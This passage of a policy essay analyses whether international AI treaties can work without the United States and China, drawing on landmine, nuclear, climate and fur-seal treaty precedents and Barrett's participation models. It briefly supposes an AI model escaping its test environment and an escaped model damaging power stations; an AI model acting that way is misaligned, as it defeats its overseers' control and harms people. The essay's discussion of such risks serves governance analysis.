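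This restraint has recently come into question. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said that the plans did not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing for tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it might miss a smaller one.

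### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has done the least to change what states outside it do. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it entered into force in 2021. By late 2025 it had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed or in NATO. Nearly all of the parties had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they had none to give up. China's arsenal has more than doubled since the vote, to about 600 warheads by 2025.

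Nuclear-armed states have actively opposed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2018 the five that the NPT recognises jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them and that they did not accept that it contributed to customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. In 2020 the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. Some banks and pension funds cite the treaty when they refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. But interest among American allies has faded. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the parties but not to the third in 2025.

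An AI treaty among countries with no frontier developers could end up in the same position.

### Whether rules influence the states that reject them

*Norms Without the Great Powers*, the 2015 article that preceded Bower's book, argues that a treaty belongs to a wider social system in which governments have to justify themselves to one another. A country that never signed may still have to explain why it does what most others have banned. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* describes how this worked on the United States. Officials said they cared about the harm mines did to civilians. Campaigners and members of Congress compared those statements with American policy and demanded an explanation. Each administration made a concession to quiet the criticism, and the next round of argument started from that concession. By 2014 the United States had adopted nearly the whole ban without joining the treaty.

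Sceptics explain the same facts by self-interest. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly sign treaties that demand little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance doesn't prove that a treaty changed anything. The dates partly support them. The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, years before the treaty. It lost little by giving up mines, because it had air power and no hostile army on its borders, and by 2014 it had spent more than $1 billion on systems that could serve as alternatives.

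Brem and Stiles had their contributors test three theories on each case: realism, which emphasises power; liberalism, which emphasises shared interests and institutions; and constructivism, which emphasises ideas of proper conduct. All three predict restraint when a weapon isn't much use, so such cases make it difficult to choose between them. The war in Ukraine was a better test, and the sceptics' predictions held up fairly well. Five members left the treaty when they thought they might need mines. Russia, which used mines on a large scale, stopped appearing supportive. In 2023 it became the first country to vote against the yearly UN resolution backing the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024).

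But self-interest doesn't easily explain why more than 150 members stayed in the treaty, some of them with dangerous neighbours, or why the United States largely avoided a related weapon whose ban it had rejected. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) says that American forces had not used cluster munitions in their own operations since 2009, although the United States did supply them to Ukraine. The report also warns that new investment is weakening the stigma. Norms seem to discourage forbidden acts, but governments still commit them when they want the result badly enough. A norm therefore protects people best against conduct that governments never valued much.

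According to Birdsall, Bower replies that going ahead without the great powers did no harm on balance to the campaigns against landmines and atrocities. This modest claim is probably correct for those two treaties, but it is less certain for Kyoto, whose members may have moved some of their emissions abroad and counted them as cuts.

### What made the difference, and how AI compares

Four conditions seem to have helped the five treaties: others could see the restricted conduct, it was worth little to the states that gave it up, the public found it shameful, and a substitute was available. The table applies these conditions to the treaties and to three kinds of AI conduct. The conditions are a rough guide, because with only five treaties, other explanations could also fit.

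| Conduct to prevent | Can others see it? | Value to states | Public stigma | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using antipersonnel mines | Yes, from the mines and their victims | Modest for most armies, higher beside a hostile neighbour | Strong | Other weapons |
| Atrocities | Often, but not always who ordered them | Varies | Strong | Lawful ways of fighting |
| Emitting greenhouse gases | Yes | High | Weak in 1997 | Few and expensive in 1997 |
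| Testing nuclear weapons | Yes, except very small tests | Modest after many tests | Strong | Simulations and small experiments |
| Having nuclear weapons | Roughly | Very high | Strong, but mostly in countries without them | None their owners accept |
| Training frontier AI | The data centre, but not what it computes | Very high | Weak so far | Older or specialised models |
| Letting AI weapons choose targets alone | Hardly | High | Fairly strong | Human approval of each attack |
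| Hiding AI incidents | Sometimes, through victims | Modest for states, higher for companies | Moderate after a serious accident | Confidential reporting |

Frontier training is harder to detect and to stigmatize than mines and nuclear tests. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The campaign against mines could show the public people who had lost their legs, whereas the worst danger from superintelligence has no victims yet. The Reuters/Ipsos poll mentioned earlier found that many people dislike the race, but that doesn't mean they consider it shameful, though a serious accident might quickly change that.

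Substitutes would not help much either. A hospital could often manage with an older or specialised model, but a government that wants a more capable general model than its rival has no substitute. The nuclear powers could stop testing partly because further tests would have taught them little, whereas AI developers still learn a great deal from each large training run. A norm alone would therefore be unlikely to stop an American or Chinese laboratory, and a treaty that relied on one would probably have as little effect as the ban on nuclear weapons.

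A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since it kills without anyone deciding to fire. The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that a victim sets off but allows similar devices that a soldier triggers by remote control. Drafters of rules for military AI could make the same distinction by allowing AI to find and track targets but requiring a person to approve each attack. The weapons would keep most of their usefulness to soldiers. The public also already understands the objection to machines that kill on their own.

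Inspectors can see whether a mine has a tripwire, but a drone that waits for human approval looks just like one that doesn't, and its owner can change one into the other with a software update. Human approval also takes time. When both sides use fast autonomous drones, or one side jams the other's radio links, waiting for a person could mean losing. Armies would then have the same reason to abandon a human-approval rule as Poland and Finland had for abandoning the mine ban. A norm might still hold in smaller conflicts, and it could make governments less willing to sell fully autonomous weapons.

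Incident reporting has better prospects, because governments' interests mostly align. A confidential scheme could protect companies' trade secrets and reputations while still warning others. A country outside the treaty could take part without signing anything, just as the United States followed much of the mine ban.

Members could also copy the nuclear monitoring network. Their hospitals, banks and government offices use American and Chinese models, so members could record many of the failures themselves and publish them. A developer would then find it more embarrassing to say nothing about a fault that several countries had reported. Members would still miss laboratory accidents that never reached a customer, such as a model escaping its test environment, unless an employee or the company told them.

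## Treaties that wait for particular states to join

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring stations are already running, but the treaty has not entered into force. Its drafters required 44 specific states to ratify it first, and nine of them have not. Drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. Requiring the United States and China to ratify may keep the treaty from ever taking effect, but without that requirement, it may burden everyone else for very little benefit.

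Almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation threshold, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Governments want one because ratifying early is risky. A government that restricted its AI companies before its neighbours did would lose business to those neighbours.

### Why large treaties are hard to hold together

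In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could force them to keep. He found that when many countries share a resource, such a treaty can improve little on what they would have done without it.

In the example, ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to each country, including those that cut nothing. Cutting q units costs a country 0.125q², so each further unit costs more than the one before. If all ten together cut Q units, a country's payoff is 10Q − 0.125q².

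A country acting alone considers only its own benefit, so it stops cutting at 40 units, where one more would cost it about 10. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another. With ten members, each extra unit cut is worth 100 to the group, so each member cuts 400 units.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
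| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty of all ten would give each country 20,000, more than five times what it gets without a treaty. But a country that left would get 32,600, because the other nine would still cut 360 units each while it went back to cutting 40. A country does better by leaving at every treaty size down to four members, where it gets 5,600 if it stays and 6,200 if it leaves. With three members it gets 4,600 either way, and Barrett assumes that it stays. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

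Making each unit more valuable doesn't produce a bigger treaty. If each unit were worth 20 instead of 10, every payoff in the table would be four times as large, so a country would still be better off leaving in exactly the same cases. The treaty would still have three members, and the gains the world missed would be four times as large.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, many countries may join a treaty, but mainly when they would have done most of what it requires anyway. Barrett suggests in *International environmental agreements reconsidered* that this may explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. A 1988 US government study estimated that making the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country made them.

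The example leaves out some tools that real treaties use, such as paying others to join or restricting trade with those that refuse. The stable number also varies with the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that as many as 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even three are too many on others.

Only two countries lead in frontier AI, and in Barrett's model two countries are more likely to cooperate than a larger group. With the same numbers, each gets 800 with a treaty and 600 without one, so both join. But a country that stays out of Barrett's treaty gains only the cleaner air that the others' efforts produce. If China kept training while the United States held back, China could also overtake its main rival, so the temptation to stay out would be stronger than the model implies.

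### What a threshold changes

Suppose the ten-country treaty applied only while all ten belonged to it. A country that left would then get 3,800 instead of 32,600, because the others would also go back to cutting 40 units each, so it would do better to stay. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why governments tempted to free-ride would accept such a condition. The example suggests that each gives up its chance to free-ride so that the others will give up theirs.

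But the threat to stop has to be believable. If one country left, the other nine would get 16,600 each by carrying on and only 3,800 by stopping. They would be tempted to sign a new treaty without the leaver, and a country that expected this would leave. The threat is easier to believe when one country's absence would make the treaty pointless, as a frontier power's absence might do to a treaty halting AI development.

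Most thresholds apply only to a treaty's entry into force. The NPT, for example, did not lapse when North Korea announced its withdrawal. A treaty that should end when an important member leaves therefore needs a separate clause saying so.

### Three treaties and the states that could block them

The NPT could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had ratified it. These three states were its depositaries, which keep the ratification documents (the text is in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They had also sponsored the treaty, so the rule gave a veto only to governments that wanted it to succeed. China, France, West Germany and Japan could not delay it by staying out. The United States and the Soviet Union both deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970, and the treaty took effect that day.

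The states that must join the test ban before it takes effect include some that had serious doubts about it. The drafters listed the 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb. *30 years later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) recounts that some governments warned in 1996 that requiring all of these countries to join would endanger the treaty. India, which was on the list, blocked agreement in the Geneva talks. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

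Of the 44, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia has revoked its ratification. Each refusal has given others a reason to wait. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, some states linked their decision to the American one, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its ratification. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt wants progress on nuclear disarmament and universal membership of the NPT before it ratifies. If the rule for entry into force had named only willing states, as the NPT's did, the ban could have been binding on Britain, France and Russia by 2000.

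To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to the text in the UN Treaty Collection. It did not name any country that had to join. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions, so the others could still reach 55% without it. But Russia produced 17%, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* noted, and if both countries stayed out, the total could not exceed about 47%. Once President Bush had rejected the protocol, it could not take effect unless Russia joined.

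In May 2004 President Putin promised that Russia would ratify the Kyoto Protocol quickly if the European Union supported its application to join the World Trade Organization, according to PBS (2004). Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments agreed to it. An emissions threshold of 65% would have given the United States a veto, while at 40% the protocol could have taken effect without the United States or Russia.

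### When AI treaties would take effect

An AI treaty could adapt Kyoto's rule by using shares of AI compute, but at most thresholds it could then take effect without China, even though China's best models are only months behind. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so it would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90%. The United States has about 72%, so any threshold above 28% would give it a veto.

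MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead from the start, and the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty would take effect once its signatories had 20% of world GDP and population. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed a different kind of condition in a 2024 TIME essay. Under its conditional AI safety treaty, members would stop training only when AI became too dangerous. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as choosing a "tripwire capability" in advance, such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and requiring stronger protections once a model has it.

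Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain how the trigger would work:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, set an amount of training compute above which the treaty's rules apply. They can revise it and add other measures.
2. Institutes or other public bodies test each model above that amount during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
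3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level.
4. If they find the risk unacceptable, the member states must make sure that development of the model pauses.

Ideally, the rules would also cover military models. The last step was broader in the 2024 version, which would have required members to halt all potentially unsafe training on their territory instead of pausing one model.

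The hardest part is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The TIME essay suggests a limit of 0.002% a year for loss of control, which it says is the standard for nuclear reactors. Nobody can measure a model's risk that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model is not too dangerous, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it is too dangerous. Many models could fall between those standards, and the proposal doesn't explain what would happen to them.

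An institute may also be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. An American body would then judge American models, and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones. (In 2025 China had several institutions doing such work but no official national institute.) A government that wanted to continue could pressure its own institute to find the risk acceptable. The recommendations include no voting rule for disagreements.

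The trigger might still make it easier for a sceptical government to join. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect never to have to pause, while a worried one gets a commitment that will matter if the danger proves real. But a model dangerous enough to set off the trigger would probably also be extremely valuable, so the commitment would be hardest to keep when it was needed.

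A risk trigger does not solve the problem of participation either. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need the United States and China as parties to be effective. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk and China was not a party, the members would have to pause while China continued.

| Treaty or proposal | Condition | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three sponsors and 40 others ratify | Any of the three sponsors |
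| Comprehensive test ban | All 44 listed states ratify | Any of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Russia, once the United States had refused |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China lead it | Either power |
| Conjecture and ControlAI treaty | 20% of world GDP and population | No single state |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | In practice, perhaps each power's own institute |

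### A treaty in two stages

Drafters could partly avoid this dilemma by setting different ratification thresholds for less demanding duties and stricter ones. Stage one would start once any ten states, for example, had ratified it. Members would test models sold in their markets, exchange the results, report serious incidents and keep a register of large data centres. Stage two would contain the stricter limits, such as a cap on training, and would start only when both the United States and China had ratified it.

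Stage one would be useful with any number of members. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security audits of developers, identity checks on cloud customers and incident reports. They expect incident reports to build support for stronger rules, because people often respond to a danger only after it has caused harm.

The test ban treaty shows some of what a treaty can do before it enters into force. By the end of 2025, its monitoring network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, which runs the network. A station in China gained certification that year. The United States also hosts stations and made a voluntary contribution on top of its dues. But until the treaty is in force, inspectors can only practise and cannot visit the site of a suspected test.

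Writing stage two into the original text would be better than adding it later, because a frontier power that had joined stage one might demand a veto over any new limits. The NPT gives its recognised nuclear states a similar veto, since each of them must approve any amendment.

But the text could not contain a fixed cap, because better algorithms would make it useless if stage two took as long to start as Kyoto did. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 5 × 10²⁰ after seven years. Members would have to keep revising the cap while they waited. Scher and colleagues include their own staged plan, which builds gradually to MIRI's full agreement.

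Each power would also prefer to ratify stage two last. The first to ratify would give up nothing until the other followed, so its ratification would prove little. The other could then demand concessions before ratifying, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol. They could avoid this by depositing their ratifications together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT.

### A power that joins only stage one

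Suppose the United States joined stage one but refused stage two. The other members would gain test results and incident reports for most of the world's frontier models, and they would not be bound by costly limits themselves. But stage two would never start, and American laboratories could go on training whatever they liked.

The wait could last a long time. The United States and China signed the nuclear test ban treaty 30 years ago and still have not ratified it. They have mostly acted as though it were in force, but a US government that joined only stage one would have less reason to limit AI training than the United States had to stop nuclear testing.

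Pollution agreements suggest that many states would stop at stage one. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 48 parties to the main convention on air pollution in Europe and North America, which set no specific limits. Only 22 had joined a later protocol that required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions.

A deadline for progress would not help much if it only led to another meeting. States that support the test ban already hold regular conferences to urge the rest to ratify. The text for the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), expressed regret that the nuclear-weapon states yet to ratify had made no tangible progress since 2023.

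Members could instead agree to vote after five years on whether to start some limits without the missing power. That would put more pressure on that power to join, but would bring back the problem that the two stages were meant to avoid. Members could also reserve the most detailed test results for states that had ratified stage two, but the United States, which has the most to share, might then share less in return.

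If China joined stage one without the United States, members could test China's open-weight models before release, as long as stage one required developers to submit them. But China would open its data centres to some scrutiny while the United States revealed nothing, so China might insist on registering only as much as the United States did.

### A power that joins and later withdraws

Suppose both powers join stage two and China later gives four months' notice of withdrawal, the period that Finke recommends. If the limits stayed in force for everyone else, the United States would have to give notice too. If it waited until China had left, Chinese developers could train for four months before American ones restarted, which would shrink a seven-month American lead to three months.

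The limits could instead lapse for both powers as soon as either left. China would then gain no advantage over the United States by withdrawing. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had a similar clause. If one of its four members broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any member could give notice, and the whole treaty would end nine months later. Barrett considers this a strong incentive to comply, because all four would have lost from a return to unlimited hunting.

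Such a clause would do less to keep the United States in. American developers would restart with their seven-month lead and seven times China's compute, so a US government that wanted to race would have little to fear from China restarting too. The clause would also let one government end the limits for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it was ending the treaty, so the treaty expired for all five at the end of 1936, and they were soon building battleships again.

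A power might also prepare in secret and give notice only when its new data centre was ready. A separate exit clause for stage one, with a longer notice period, could make this harder. If that period were 12 months and a power gave notice on both stages together, inspectors would keep their access for eight months after the limits lapsed. A power could give notice on stage one earlier, but that would warn everyone of its plans. It could also expel the inspectors, but that would breach the treaty and send the other side a clear signal.

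Drafters could let the remaining members override the automatic ending. Barrett mentions a locust-control agreement among Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan that ends if membership falls below three, unless the last two choose to continue. In an AI treaty, the limits could lapse when one power left unless the other chose to keep them. If China withdrew, the United States could use part of its lead to finish safety work before restarting development.

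## Whether a treaty without both is worth building

Ten willing states could start a first stage like the one described above, and more than ten may be willing. In September 2026, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. Critics think a treaty without them would be futile or even harmful. Supporters answer that it would make joining later easier for the two powers, and would protect its members even if they never joined.

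### Futility

The charge of futility can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger comes from developing frontier AI.
2. Developers in the United States and China do nearly all of that work.
3. A treaty changes only what its parties do.
4. So a treaty without those two countries leaves nearly all of the danger in place.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on which danger the treaty is about.

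| Aim | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|
| Preventing superintelligence | Yes, unless members can coerce or persuade the two powers |
| Limiting misuse | Partly. Premise 1 is incomplete, because the damage also depends on how well the victims can defend themselves |
| Restraining military AI | Not among other states. Premise 2 is false here, because a drone that picks its own targets doesn't need a frontier model |
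| Sharing incident reports | Partly. Premise 1 is incomplete, because many failures happen where people use a system, not where a company trained it |
| Spreading benefits | Premise 1 is beside the point, but members still can't share models they don't have |
| Protecting members from imported systems | No. Premise 1 is incomplete, and premise 3 is false because import rules also affect foreign sellers |

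Supporters of a treaty most often attack Premise 3, since the EU already regulates companies based elsewhere. Leicht doubts that this can be repeated. He argues that such laws work best the first time, when mid-level officials can negotiate them quietly and companies have adapted before anyone powerful objects. European data-protection law succeeded this way, but AI now has the attention of presidents, so resistance begins before the rules are settled.

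*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) replies that a group is harder to stop than a single country. The United States threatened tariffs against individual European countries that refused to repeal their digital services taxes, but the EU as a whole adopted its data-protection law and the AI Act over American opposition. This is a fair argument for acting as a group, but the EU passed both laws before 2025, so neither shows what a group could adopt over the present administration's opposition.

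Premise 2 might not stay true. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, he guessed that it would need some three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and the published summary adds about $100 billion to the price for every six months of delay. He expects it won't happen. If it did, there would be another competitor to restrain, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that coordination gets harder as development spreads to more countries. Members could promise now not to join the race, while most of them have nothing to lose by it. The richest members, however, would give up what Leicht considers their only certain protection against being cut off from American models.

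For preventing superintelligence, the argument is sound today. American developers may be the best hope of getting around it. In September the leaders of several AI companies called for slower frontier development, and nearly 1,400 employees signed a statement asking for the tools to make that possible. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry still has to agree on what would count as a slower pace, which could mean limits on capabilities, on computing power or on the share of computing power used for research. A treaty among other states could supply a definition for willing companies to adopt. But Leicht adds that if even one major developer refused, almost as much risk would remain.

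### Harm

A treaty that achieved little could still do damage. Critics who make this argument need to show that the treaty would do real harm and that the harm would outweigh its benefits. The possible harms are quite different, and most of them depend on the treaty's content.

A treaty without the United States and China could slow careful developers and leave reckless ones alone, but it would cover few developers of either sort. A cap set at the frontier would not affect Mistral or Cohere, while one as low as MIRI's would stop them without limiting developers in California. If the United Kingdom joined, Google DeepMind's London laboratory would have to obey the limits, but Google could move the restricted work to the United States.

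A treaty without both countries could also give voters false assurance that governments had dealt with the problem. News coverage of September's appeal is mildly encouraging, since The Hague Insider mentioned the two missing powers in its opening lines. The risk is probably greater inside governments, where officials administering the treaty can count meetings and reports as progress.

The risk of provoking Washington is a more serious worry. Leicht told Reed that Washington could punish its allies in areas unrelated to AI, for example by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence, including over Ukraine. He was talking about a joint frontier model, which would compete directly with American companies. An embargo on chipmaking equipment would probably bring a similar response, but an agreement to exchange test results gives Washington much less reason to be angry.

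The last drawback is that treaty work keeps advocates from doing other things. Leicht makes this argument to AI safety advocates. Capable advocates and money are limited, so work on treaties displaces other work. He thinks credibility matters more. When advocates ask a government to use its scarce influence in Washington for a benefit to the whole world, ministers stop listening to them on subjects where they could be useful, such as defence against misuse. Some advocates reply that avoiding human extinction is in every country's national interest. Leicht answers that, even if this is true, nobody has got very far with that argument.

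Oladimeji, writing from Nigeria in an online discussion of Leicht's essay, rejects the choice and argues that a Nigerian policymaker who understands how AI systems fail can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. This is convincing for expertise, which can be reused, but less so for diplomatic favours. A government that accepts a tariff to defend a treaty can't offer the same concession again for access to a model.

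### Does outside pressure discredit safety work in America?

Leicht also claims that foreign campaigns damage the cause of AI safety inside the United States. He reasons that the administration rejects international governance, many American voters dislike European technology policy, and concern about AI safety has become associated with both. American advocates, he writes, often have to deny that they want to import European ideas. Campaigners also announced that they hoped to constrain the United States from outside, which made it harder to get milder treaties that might have done some of this unnoticed.

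He cites no poll, vote or named case. He concedes that the most damaging perception, that a movement is trying to regulate the American economy behind voters' backs, "hasn't yet spread".

Events since he wrote in January 2026 mostly count against his argument. The EU began enforcing its rules on frontier developers in August, and the next month leaders of American companies were calling for a slowdown. When Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the idea, they talked about losing to China, not about taking orders from Brussels. Leicht and Singer themselves list as obstacles the president's lack of interest, the possible use of antitrust law against companies that coordinate, and verification methods that are still "nascent". This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that American support for safety rules would have grown faster without the foreign campaigns.

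Better evidence for the general mechanism comes from Beijing. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September appeal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. A warning can evidently sound like a trick because it comes from a rival, and if so, it matters who sponsors a treaty. Franklin (2026) sees an opportunity here for middle powers, because Europe's quarrels with Washington may make China less inclined to treat European proposals as American ones.

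Leicht's warning therefore applies best to treaties whose declared purpose is to force the United States to stop. It's a weak objection to a treaty on testing or incident reports, which American companies could accept without anyone losing face.

### Preparation

Supporters of starting early argue that institutions and verification methods take years to build. A change of government or a serious incident might make a frontier power willing to join, but perhaps not for long. It could quickly join a treaty that already exists, whereas drafting a new one might take too long.

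Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, makes this case most fully in a paper on the deadlock over AI governance. It considers coordination close to impossible under present conditions and recommends preparing for a crisis that might change them. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, for instance, states agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. Chatham House attributes this partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave states somewhere to negotiate. They took only five months to adopt conventions on early warning and emergency assistance, and the agency had already published guidelines on both.

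A ready draft also helped with hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment to phase them down, and Chatham House notes that the text was complete years before governments were ready to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. China's accession to the NPT is also encouraging because it came only seven months after China decided in principle to join.

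But the United States already belonged to the institutions behind these successes. It was a leading member of the atomic energy agency, as was the Soviet Union, and it had written the refrigerants draft. An AI body that Washington had spent years denouncing would be in a weaker position. The closest precedent for building an institution before the major powers join is the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, and neither the United States nor China has ratified that treaty.

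A crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Chatham House compares three crises. The 2008 financial crisis produced lasting reforms because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority and means to respond. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, led to reforms in Britain but very few internationally, because no international body was responsible for the response. The World Health Organization had that role during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had no enforcement powers, and governments blamed one another.

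An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic. If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese power stations, China might suspect an attack and the United States might deny responsibility. Treaty members could help by having investigators ready whom both sides trusted. Chatham House suggests building on the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with teams from allied countries, though a team of American allies would have trouble persuading China.

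A change of government is easier to put a date on. Franklin thinks Trump's successor might want to repair relations with allies, and might accept safety principles that the other major countries had already adopted. President Biden rejoined the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, and it took effect for the United States 30 days later. He could act that fast because the agreement already existed and he didn't need the Senate's approval, though Trump could leave just as easily. Leicht expects less from an election, since even a Democratic president would not be keen on Europeans regulating American AI companies.

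The argument depends on how much preparation improves the chance that a willing power joins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a frontier power becomes willing to join within ten years. Once willing, it has a 20% chance of joining a working treaty before it loses interest if nothing is prepared, and a 40% chance if everything is. Preparation then raises the overall chance from 6% to 12%. The members can do little to change the 30%. If a willing power would have built its own arrangements anyway, the 40% falls back towards 20% and the members have gained almost nothing.

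The following developments would suggest that preparation was more than hope:

- Inspectors pass a realistic trial. One member could secretly carry out a forbidden training run in its own data centre, to see whether another member's inspectors noticed.
- American or Chinese organisations start using parts of the treaty without joining, for instance by submitting models for testing.
- Likely candidates for president in 2028 say that they would join.
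- Members act on a bad test result, even when it means delaying a model that their own companies want.

The trial is the most useful of these because members could hold it without anyone's permission, and they would learn from a failure what to fix. If none of the four had happened by January 2029, when a new president takes office, the treaty would become hard to defend as preparation.

Campaigners have already tried an easier form of preparation by calling at the United Nations for "red lines", agreed limits on what AI may do. Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of these red lines. A working inspectorate would be harder to forget than a declaration because it at least has staff, equipment and practice.

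### The members' own interest

The last argument doesn't depend on the United States or China changing their minds. It is that countries without frontier developers still suffer from AI's failures and misuse, that they can reduce this harm by testing models, warning one another and strengthening their defences, and that they can do so better together. Leicht is an unlikely source for the first premise, but he states it best. He told Reed that most countries are by default heading for "all the risk" and few of the benefits.

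WannaCry shows how useful an early warning can be. The attack exploited a known software flaw that had a fairly simple fix. It affected more than a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service, and some shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. A researcher ended the outbreak that evening by registering a domain name, but the attack still cost the service £92 million. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

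It may be sensible for states to start with informal cooperation and later turn whatever proves useful into binding duties. Intelligence partners already share warnings, and the safety institutes already test models jointly. Ratifying a treaty would take years, and AI changes within months. But voluntary arrangements depend on goodwill and annual budgets, while a treaty can oblige governments to pass on warnings and to protect the companies that report. Members wouldn't need identical laws. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how states can aim for "functional equivalence", in which different national rules achieve the same level of security.

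Members also need access to a model to test it. Winter-Levy reports that when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it also temporarily stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. A shared laboratory in Paris or Seoul would have had no access to the models it needed to test.

How much this matters depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives. While the gap is small, members can download and study most of the models that criminals might use. If it grew, somebody with a better model might find the flaws in members' hospitals and banks before the members did. The protection is therefore real but incomplete, and there is hardly any against a superintelligence that its developers had lost control of.

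### Putting the effort into a US-China deal

Governments that mainly fear a catastrophe might do better to help Washington and Beijing reach an agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, that depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much each trusts the other. Once they agree, the two governments could bring in their allies, as *The Closing Window* suggests.

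With the invented yearly risks used earlier, a halt by the United States and China alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe about twelve times as much as a halt by every other country. Raising the chance of a deal between the two by one percentage point would therefore do about as much good as raising the chance of a treaty among the other countries by twelve points.

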